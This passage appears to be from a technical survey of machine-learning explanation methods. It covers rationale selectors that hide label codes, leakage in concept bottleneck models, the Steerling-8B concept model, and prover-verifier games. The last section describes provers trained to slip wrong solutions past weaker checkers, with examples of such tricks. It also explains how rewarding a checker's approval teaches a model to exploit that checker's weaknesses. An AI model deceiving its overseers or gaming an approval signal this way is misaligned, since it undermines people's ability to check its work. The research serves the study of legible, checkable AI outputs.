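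The adversary works less well when the evidence is spread out. In the reviews that discussed only appearance, the complement predictor was still right 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it had nothing to read. The selector could show only about eight words, too few to remove all the clues from the rest of the review. The Explanation Game makes a related objection that people usually want only the main reasons, and that demanding all the evidence makes explanations longer and harder to absorb.

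A selection can also carry a code even when it leaves out nothing the adversary could use. The selector may show all the relevant words but arrange the gaps between them to signal the answer. The predictor may then ignore the words and use the gaps, because the penalty that makes the selector show the evidence doesn't make the predictor use it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, instead compare the selection with the full text. They train the network to produce similar features and outputs for both, and report large improvements over earlier methods. A lone comma would probably fail the comparison of features. However, the network is still learning those features during this training, so the comparison isn't an independent check.

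The Explanation Game uses simpler safeguards, described earlier. By the end of training, the explainer receives the classifier's decision only 20% of the time. It can never use function words, which removes the easiest codes, such as "the" for one class and "of" for the other. But the explainer always has the full input, so it can learn to work out the decision itself, and content words can also serve as signals.

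### ALIGN: a mask that guides an image classifier

A recent version of joint training keeps the full input available to the predictor. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ALIGN, which trains an image classifier together with a "masker". The masker assigns each part of an image a weight between 0 and 1, and the classifier learns to base its decision on the parts with high weights.

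The two modules take turns. When the masker trains, the classifier stays fixed. Let p_in be the classifier's probability for the correct class when it receives only the highlighted region, and p_out the same probability for everything else. The masker minimises

(p_in − p_out − 1)² + λ₁ · (size of mask) + λ₂ · (roughness of mask)

so it looks for a small, smooth region that contains the evidence and leaves none outside. Then the masker stays fixed and the classifier trains. Its loss combines ordinary prediction error, a regularisation term based on blended images and a penalty for any mismatch between the mask and the classifier's own saliency map. The map comes from Grad-CAM, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image raised the score for a class.

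ALIGN is less vulnerable to label encoding than L2X because its classifier never trains on masked images, so it isn't directly trained to read a code from them. But the masker learns from the classifier's responses to images with large parts removed, which are unlike any the classifier was trained on. The masker could find masks that happen to produce confident answers that the visible parts of the image don't justify.

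ALIGN improved accuracy in most cases. The table compares it with ordinary training of the same kind of network on four photo collections and on wildlife images from four camera locations.

| Data set | Ordinary training | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| LabelMe | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Caltech101 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| SUN09 | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Location 38 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Location 43 | 76.4% | 72.5% |
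| Location 46 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Location 100 | 88.5% | 90.5% |

Accuracy rose on six data sets and fell on two, by 0.6 and 3.9 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that small losses can occur when the mask omits relevant features. When they trained on one photo collection and tested on another, ALIGN had the best accuracy of five methods in 8 of 12 combinations. That fits their explanation for the gains, that a classifier should transfer better if it ignores backgrounds, which vary between collections.

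The evidence for the explanations is more mixed than the abstract's claim of superior quality suggests. The paper scores them for sufficiency, meaning how well the highlighted region alone supports the prediction, and for comprehensiveness, meaning how much the prediction worsens without that region. Among seven methods, ALIGN was best on sufficiency for three of the eight data sets and on comprehensiveness for four. These scores also closely resemble what the masker is trained to maximise.

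In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers blurred the background of each image, using either ALIGN's mask or one from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to decide what counted as background. Five classifiers were more accurate with ALIGN's masks than with SAM's. Four of them had trained without the masker, so a private code between ALIGN's two modules would not have helped them. When volunteers compared the masks directly, they preferred ALIGN's in 149 cases and SAM's in 115.

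### Scores that training has already used

Before joint training, the accuracy of a predictor that receives only the selected words is a reasonable measure of whether those words are sufficient. Once the selector is trained to raise that accuracy, a high value can mean either that the words are good evidence or that the choice of words encodes the label. The same applies to any other explanation score used in training. A complement predictor's accuracy stops being an independent measure once the selector has been trained against it, and a Grad-CAM map is weaker evidence of which parts of an image a classifier uses after the classifier has been trained to make the map match a mask.

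This also affects the comparison between REAL-X and its rivals. REAL-X's predictor learns from random selections, as EVAL-X does, so REAL-X is trained against a predictor very similar to the one that tests it. Even so, its accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X, apparently because some of its selections suited the quirks of its own predictor. The radiologists' rankings are better evidence in its favour, because the training did not use their judgement.

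A test no longer gives independent evidence once a designer has used its scores to choose λ or the best of many training runs, even if the test was never part of the loss. Jethani and colleagues discuss using EVAL-X in this way to pick a good L2X or INVASE model. They point out that the best solution to the joint objective uses a code, so this procedure can only succeed by finding runs that optimised the objective poorly.

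An independent evaluator therefore must not be used in training or model selection. It can be a model trained on random selections from separate data, a group of classifiers trained without the selector, or people. The Explanation Game shows why people are worth including. Its jointly trained explainer sent messages averaging fewer than three words. On film reviews, the machine layperson recovered the classifier's decision from these messages 98.5% of the time, and human readers did so 96.8% of the time. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the machine's rate was 93.5%, the highest for any explainer in that test, but the human readers' rate was 58.0%, the lowest.

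## Predictions routed through named concepts, and the information that leaks past them

Selectors can develop a code because nothing in their training fixes what a selected word means. Concept bottleneck models fix the meaning in advance by training on data that people have labeled with named concepts, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "black wings" in a bird photograph. One network, the concept predictor, estimates these concepts from the input. A second, the label predictor, predicts the answer from the estimates alone, so the concepts serve as the explanation.

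*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. Its main attraction is that a person can correct the explanation and get a new answer. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value, and the model recomputes how severe the arthritis is. A model that predicts concepts alongside the answer doesn't allow this, because editing its concepts doesn't change the answer.

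### Two losses and three training orders

Write g for the concept predictor and f for the label predictor. The concept loss compares g(x) with the true concepts c, and the prediction loss compares f(g(x)) with the true answer y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the pair:

- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and fits f to the answers using the true concepts as input. The two networks first work together when the finished model runs.
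- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to g's estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_pred(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where the sum runs over the concepts.

With λ at zero, joint training produces an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

The team used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The X-ray figures are root mean square errors. The last row shows an ordinary network. The team measured its concept errors by fitting linear models to its hidden layer after training.

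| Training | X-rays: error in severity | X-rays: concept error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade, so the images probably contain little else that would help predict it. On the birds, independent and sequential training raised the error rate by 6.5 and 6.8 percentage points over the ordinary network, and joint training raised it by 2.4. Another network, which predicted attributes and species side by side without routing one through the other, had a species error rate of only 16.2%. So learning the attributes helped, but having to predict species from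 them alone reduced accuracy.

Joint training looks like the best of the three training orders for birds, since its attribute errors were slightly lower too. But we can't tell from an average error rate whether the concept scores also carry information beyond the concepts.

### How a score for "has wings" can identify a species

Suppose two species differ only in a feature that no concept covers. Both have wings, so the true value of "has wings" is 1 for both and can't distinguish them. But the label predictor receives the concept predictor's score, which is between 0 and 1. If that score is 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, the label predictor can tell them apart, unless both scores are rounded to 1.

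Leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information about the answer beyond what the concept's name describes. It resembles label encoding, except that the extra information is encoded in the value's decimals rather than in the choice of words.

Leakage can lower the joint loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of p for a concept that is present gives a concept loss of −ln p. Scoring both species at 0.97 gives an average concept loss of 0.030. Lowering one score to 0.91 raises that average to 0.062, but it lets the prediction loss fall from 0.693, the loss of a coin toss, to almost zero. The joint loss therefore falls whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 22. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. A much larger λ wouldn't necessarily prevent leakage, because the concept predictor could score the two species at 0.969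 and 0.970 and the label predictor could magnify the difference with a large weight.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tests for leakage by comparing trained models with an oracle, a label predictor that receives the true concepts. The jointly trained model had a much lower error than the oracle, so it must have used information that the true concepts don't contain. The independently and sequentially trained models performed about as well as the oracle.

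Leakage also means that a true correction to a concept can make the final prediction worse. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. Someone who confirms that an animal has fur and sets that score to 1 overwrites one of the two scores that together distinguish cats from dogs.

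### Leakage without joint training

Sequential training, in which the concept predictor is trained first and without reference to the task, removes the incentive to encode the answer, but the predictor's outputs can still carry information about it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and a label predictor that relied on them should have been right 50% of the time. With sequential training, it was right 69% of the time.

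The concept scores depend on how far each image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, or between fives and other digits. A 9, for example, might look more like a 4 than a 0 does and get a slightly higher score for four, although both scores round to zero. These distances show where the image lies relative to the others, which helps to predict whether the digit is odd. Concepts that the team defined by random cuts through the data leaked information in the same way, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

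If a model predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for "increased tremors", a strong link between the score and the diagnosis doesn't establish that tremors and the disease occur together in the data. The score may predict the diagnosis for some other reason.

Independent training gives the label predictor only true values, so it never learns to interpret small differences between scores. This method had the highest error on the X-rays and was within 0.3 points of the worst on the birds, which is one reason researchers have looked for other remedies.

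### Yes-or-no concepts

A hard concept model passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor, while a soft one passes scores. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft models were highly accurate on two artificial data sets whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

But rounding also discards uncertainty. A score of 0.55 for "has wings" may mean that branches hide half the bird, and the label predictor should then be less confident. One solution is to draw many sets of yes-or-no values and average the resulting predictions. The 2022 paper does this by running the concept predictor repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random. On data sets with ambiguous concepts, this was more accurate than rounding once.

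Havasi and colleagues found another reason why hard models lose accuracy. Concept predictors usually predict each concept independently from the input. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to contain a cat or a lizard, "fur" and "scales" each get a probability of 50%. Sampling them separately produces an animal with both a quarter of the time and one with neither another quarter of the time. Their autoregressive model predicts concepts one at a time, using the earlier ones, so it can learn that fur rules out scales.

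They tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records. For the hospital records, the task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, and the concepts are conditions such as "severe fever". Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model gets every concept right.

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: answer | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
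| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

On the birds, the plain hard model was 3.2 points less accurate than the best soft model, and the autoregressive version narrowed the gap to 1.0. On the hospital records, the autoregressive model was the most accurate of all. The bird comparison isn't quite even, because the hard models had a larger label predictor and trained for more than twice as long.

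At λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues chose for birds, the joint model in Havasi and colleagues' replication got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of photographs, while the independent model did so for nearly half. Yet Koh and colleagues reported that their joint model got only 3.1% of attributes wrong, or about 3.5 per photograph, and the independent model made slightly more mistakes on average. If the two teams' models behaved alike, the independent model's mistakes were concentrated in fewer photographs, while the joint model's were spread over nearly all of them. One would expect this pattern if joint training had changed a few attribute scores in each photograph to signal the species.

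The corrections showed the same pattern. As the team replaced more concepts with their true values, the hard models improved, while the sequential and joint soft models soon got worse and still gave wrong answers when every concept was correct.

Hard concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about where an input lies in the input space. Ten such concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and a flexible label predictor can learn which label each combination tends to indicate. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) raises the same concern about irrelevant concepts.

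### A channel without a name

Training encourages leakage most when the named concepts leave out something important. One possible remedy is to add an unnamed channel for the missing information, so that the model can use it without encoding it in the named concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on an artificial task with three independent numbers, where the answer is yes if at least two are positive. A model that received only the true signs of the first two numbers reached an AUC of 0.875, the best possible with those signs, because when they differ the answer depends entirely on the third. A jointly trained model whose two concepts were the same two signs reached 0.999, so its concept scores must also have carried information about the third. The team then added an unlabelled unit for the missing sign, but it didn't reliably learn that sign and sometimes picked up information about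 the two named signs instead.

Havasi and colleagues had more success with a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. Their training method probably explains the difference. The label predictor receives the true named concepts during training, so the prediction loss changes only the unnamed ones. When they withheld some of the named concepts, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the joint soft model. Corrections to the named concepts still worked.

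They also estimate how much a user loses by ignoring the channel. Their completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I(y; c) is the information about the answer in the named concepts, and I(y; c, x) is the information in the concepts and the input together. If the concepts supply 1.5 of the 2 bits available, C is 0.75. The price is computation. Going by the reported times, the full method took about 19 times as long to train as a soft model on the hospital records and between five and six times as long on the birds.

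Other researchers are less favourable to side channels. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* says they reduce interpretability and make corrections less effective. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classes an unrestricted path around the concepts as a direct route for leakage. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. A side channel can keep extra information out of the named concepts while making the answer depend less on them.

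### Measuring leakage

Leakage tends to raise accuracy, so ordinary tests don't reveal it as a fault. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's sex and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper's measure of leakage starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer. It compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the answer, then averages the gaps where the learned ones predict it better.

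Most other measures use information theory. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where ĉ stands for the soft scores, c for the hard values and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer. For two equally common species with wings, knowing that a bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing that the score is 0.91 or 0.97 leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

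*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage for four kinds of concept model. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
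| Concept embedding (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such representations tend to amplify leakage. The model's higher leakage is consistent with this, although the table's results come from a single training run. The energy-based model has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction passes through the concepts.

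Researchers also have to estimate the amount of information, usually by training a classifier to extract it. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They validated their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the leakage. On real data, a classifier too weak to find a subtle code would give too low an estimate.

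### Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs applied the idea to text generation with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The company released it in February 2026, and the August paper by Madsen and colleagues describes how it works. The model fills in masked words in blocks of up to 64 at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right.

Since no suitable list of concepts existed, the team generated one. A language model gave 44 million passages short tags, 14 million of them distinct. Clustering and filtering reduced these to 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad themes such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, along with a few labels for tone and similar attributes. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

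The labels therefore come from models, and people checked whether they make sense. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. For 34 concepts, annotators also rated candidate names without knowing their source. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

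The concept module sits just before the model's output layer. An ordinary language model computes a list of numbers h for each position in the text and uses it to score every possible word. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score for a candidate word w is exactly

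k̂·W_w + û·W_w + ε·W_w

where W_w holds the output layer's weights for that word. If "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 2.1 to the score for "olive", removing that term from the sum lowers the score by 2.1. After a second training stage, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each word.

### What the exact decomposition leaves open

In Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the module, although the paper describes the direct path from h to the output as removed. The split doesn't by itself force the model to rely on named concepts, so any pressure to do so has to come from training.

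Training adds three penalties to the usual language-modelling loss. The first compares the active concepts with the labels. Because each label covers a whole passage rather than a single word, this penalty uses the model's probability that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage, which is one minus the product of the probabilities that it is absent at each masked position. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. The second penalty trains the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, and the third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also removes parts of the residual at random, at a rate of 10% in the first stage and 30% in the second.

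Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because the model lost too much capability when everything had to pass through the concepts, even with three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. They tested this at a smaller scale, with models of about one billion parameters.

The paper's main measure of how much the concepts contribute is

(|k̂·W_w| + |û·W_w|) / (|k̂·W_w| + |û·W_w| + |ε·W_w|)

averaged over predictions. Steerling-8B scores 0.876. It would be easy to read this as 88% of each prediction passing through named concepts, but the numerator includes the unnamed ones. A model in which named concepts supplied 2% and unnamed ones 86% would score about the same as one with the shares reversed, so 88% is only an upper limit on the named share.

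The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named part adds 6 to a word's score, the unnamed part subtracts 5, and the residual adds 1, the measure is 11/12, or 92%. Yet the residual accounts for half of the final score of 2.

The paper acknowledges a separate problem, leakage, with the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum would still report that concept's effect correctly, but the concept's name would not fully describe what it encodes. To prevent this, the team often replaced the model's own concept activations with the true labels during training, as in independent training. They always did this at first, then half of the time, and by the end of the second stage not at all, because no labels are available when people use the model. During that last stage, the language-modelling loss could push extra information into the named concepts. None of the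 paper's four interpretability measures would directly detect this, since none compares what a concept's activation reveals about the next word with what its true label reveals.

### The scaling runs with and without the concept module

To test whether the module reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained small left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the module. These four families used the same data, optimiser and training schedule. For each family, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four computing budgets, found the size with the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a power law in which loss is proportional to computation raised to some exponent. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster as computation increases. A separate fit estimates the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

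| Model family | Exponent | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The fixed offset mentioned earlier is a shift in the exponents, of 0.010 for left-to-right models and 0.019 for diffusion models, rather than a constant gap in loss. So over a thousandfold increase in computation, adding the module makes loss fall by about 7% more for left-to-right models and 12% more for diffusion models. The exponents alone don't give the size of the gap at any particular scale.

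If the table is taken literally, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones and reach a much lower floor. That is hard to believe, because the concept module adds penalties and leaves the output layer with the same information. Madsen and colleagues give a likely reason for the steeper slope, which is that the module handicaps small models more than large ones. The concept list has the same length at every scale, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with ten million and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

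The runs are therefore decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but much weaker evidence about its size at eight billion parameters. A forecast from the small concept models put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 is the forecast's error. It doesn't measure the penalty, because both numbers describe models with the module.

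Madsen and colleagues also report that all four interpretability measures improve with scale. One of them, the concept loss, is hard to interpret because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002. In the team's test of the labelling model, a passage had about eight concepts. At that rate, giving every concept the same tiny probability would achieve a loss of about 0.0023. The concepts' share of the prediction also rose, but this again includes the unnamed concepts.

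### Comparisons with other models, and what an independent test would need

The result that puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of similar-sized models doesn't come from a matched test. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), made a similar claim about models trained on two to seven times more data.

The team's own results show that changes in data and training can move a score by far more than the 10% at issue. Steerling-8B solved 14.0% of a set of school mathematics problems after the first training stage and 44.4% after the second, which used more mathematics and code and a different masking schedule. The comparison with other models also leaves out the two programming tests the team had run on Steerling-8B, where it scored only 8.5% and 11.0%.

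An outside reader objected in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this concern, since every active concept enters the sum that produces the output. Steering experiments, in which the team added a concept's direction to the model's internal state, provide a little more evidence that the concepts matter. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the resulting text, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt asked for the concept and 1.07 with steering, though steered text was less fluent. At the time, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, didn't respond to steering at any strength, and the team later trained the model specifically to respond.

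So a concept's name often describes what the concept does when someone turns it up. But this doesn't show that the named concepts drive ordinary predictions, so the objection still stands there. A model could respond well to steering and still normally rely on its unnamed concepts.

All of these measurements come from the developer, and no outside group seems to have published a test. A useful test would compare Steerling-8B's loss with that of the same eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module. It would also measure how well Steerling-8B predicts text with the unnamed concepts and the residual removed, and then again with the named concepts' activations replaced by the true labels. If predictions became much worse with the true labels, the activations had been carrying information beyond the concepts they are named for.

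## Solutions written for a weaker checker, and their cost in accuracy

A list of active concepts shows what a language model detected, but the reader still has to trust that the answer follows from those concepts. A model can also write out a solution that a reader can check step by step, even if the reader couldn't have solved the problem alone. Several teams have trained models to do this by rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can judge correctly. In the best-known experiment, the solutions stayed readable for people, but the model was less accurate than it would have been if trained only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax.

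A solution can be checkable without describing how the model reasoned. If a model is asked whether 8,633 is prime and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97", anyone can multiply the factors to confirm that it isn't, but they can't tell how the model found them. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned, whether well or badly, from legibility, which lets a reader verify the solution. A rejected loan applicant could therefore receive a sound, checkable case for the rejection that has little to do with why the bank's model rejected him.

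### A game between a prover and a checker

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training method. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker but trusted checker. The checker is trained to give the right answer, while the prover is trained to make the checker answer yes, whatever the right answer is. The prover therefore helps the checker when the right answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the right answer is no.

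Two properties borrowed from complexity theory define success:

- **Completeness:** when the right answer is yes, some prover can always convince the checker.
- **Soundness:** when the right answer is no, no prover can trick the checker into saying yes.

Multiplying factors to check whether a number is composite has both properties. The prover can send two smaller factors of any composite number, and no message makes a prime number pass.

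Whether training finds such a test depends on who commits first. If the checker sees the question before choosing its rule, it can pick the rule "say yes" or "say no" and ignore the prover. If the prover commits first, any informative message helps the checker reject false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues prove that the outcome is always complete and sound if the checker commits to a rule before the question appears and the prover then finds its best response. When both commit at once, good outcomes are possible, but so is one in which the checker ignores the prover.

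In one experiment, the checker had to report the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image, but could process only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When there was no plus of the colour the prover was arguing for, it sent the location of the most similar patch, and the checker learned to reject it.

The team then froze the checker and kept training the prover to fool it. The checker still rejected every false claim. Another checker, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, accepted every false claim. A fully cooperative pair has no reason to develop a real test, because any signal for "yes" will do, as with the full stops and commas that encoded labels in beer reviews. (The paper's tables call these scores precision, but a checker that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision. The captions call them specificity, the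 share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adapted the game to grade-school math problems. The prover now had to find a numerical answer as well as justify it, so the game could affect its accuracy. They define completeness as the prover's solutions being correct and the checker accepting them. Soundness means the checker rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so the team aimed for high rates.

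They used models from the GPT-4 family, and a prompt told the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. Training ran in rounds:

1. Train the checker to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover against this checker. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that score well, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that score well.
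3. Add the new solutions to the checker's training data and begin again.

Both models restart from their original parameters in each round, so only the checker's training data changes between rounds. Each new checker trains on tricks that fooled the previous one.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of the tricks. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father is 75. To catch this error, a checker has to compare the solution with the question.

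### How the reward can lower accuracy

The reward that worked best depends on V′, the checker's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution with V′ above zero earns V′ if its answer suits the prover's role and −V′ if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1. For a helpful prover, four solutions might earn:

| Solution | V′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
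| Correct and clear | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and implausible | −1.5 | −1 |

The correct but hard-to-follow solution gets a lower reward than the wrong but fairly convincing one. If the prover can solve some problems only in ways the checker can't follow, this reward discourages those solutions. The resulting loss of accuracy is one likely source of the tax.

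The team's theorem links the game to completeness and soundness, but it assumes the opposite ranking, in which any solution that suits the prover's role ranks above any that doesn't. They also tried a reward that follows this ranking, but training went worse. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A checker can then learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning to find mistakes.

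### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison with the game, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

The team then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, which most need checking.

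The game avoided this decline. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, and the prover had become considerably better at the problems. But its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. If the game achieved half the gain, as OpenAI reported, these figures would put the starting model at about 40%.

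This is good evidence that training for a small model's benefit can help people too, which the team found surprising. It is weaker evidence about the size of the tax:

- The problems come from a single, fairly easy data set with standardised solutions.
- The human test left out problems for which 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round.
- The team could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, at a less accurate but more readable point. They knew of no principled way to choose it.
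- The prover's written solution also served as its working. Kirchner and colleagues note that a model allowed to work in one text and explain in another might lose less accuracy, or none.

They also report that people in an earlier pilot found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. If this result holds, the game trains a model skilled at deceiving people alongside the helpful prover. However, the pilot's ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

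### The right size of checker

The human test used a prover whose checker had about a thousandth of its training computation. Other sizes changed the result:

| Checker's training computation, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Similar training behaviour throughout the range |
| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, and a checker that didn't become harder to fool |

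With the smallest checker, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father turned the ages into dollars and arrived at 385. Such a checker may be unable to tell good solutions from bad ones, so its scores give the prover no useful training signal. When the checker is the same size as the prover, Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can predict the checker's mistakes too easily. I think a checker as capable as the prover can probably also follow solutions that people can't, so training puts less pressure on the prover to write clearly. The team can't rule out that either checker size would have worked with better training settings.

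Within the workable range, larger checkers were harder to fool. In separate attacks, the team trained provers only to deceive. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a checker with a hundredth of the prover's computation, at least within 8,000 training steps. Checkers with a thousandth of the prover's computation could still be fooled until the last of the five rounds.

A designer therefore has to choose a checker that suits both the intended reader and the prover. As provers grow, a checker that grows with them may accept solutions that are harder for people to follow, while one kept at a person's level may become too weak to train against. Nobody has yet tested with people how far provers can grow before these problems appear.

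### Rewarding whatever convinces

A prover can convince a checker with a sound solution or by exploiting a mistake the checker tends to make. A reward that measures only how convinced the checker is doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose the clerk who reviews the bank's memos approves 90% of plain, correct memos and 95% of those packed with official-looking figures, whether or not they are correct. A model rewarded for approval will learn to pack its memos with figures. More training makes this worse because it gives the model more chances to find the clerk's weaknesses.

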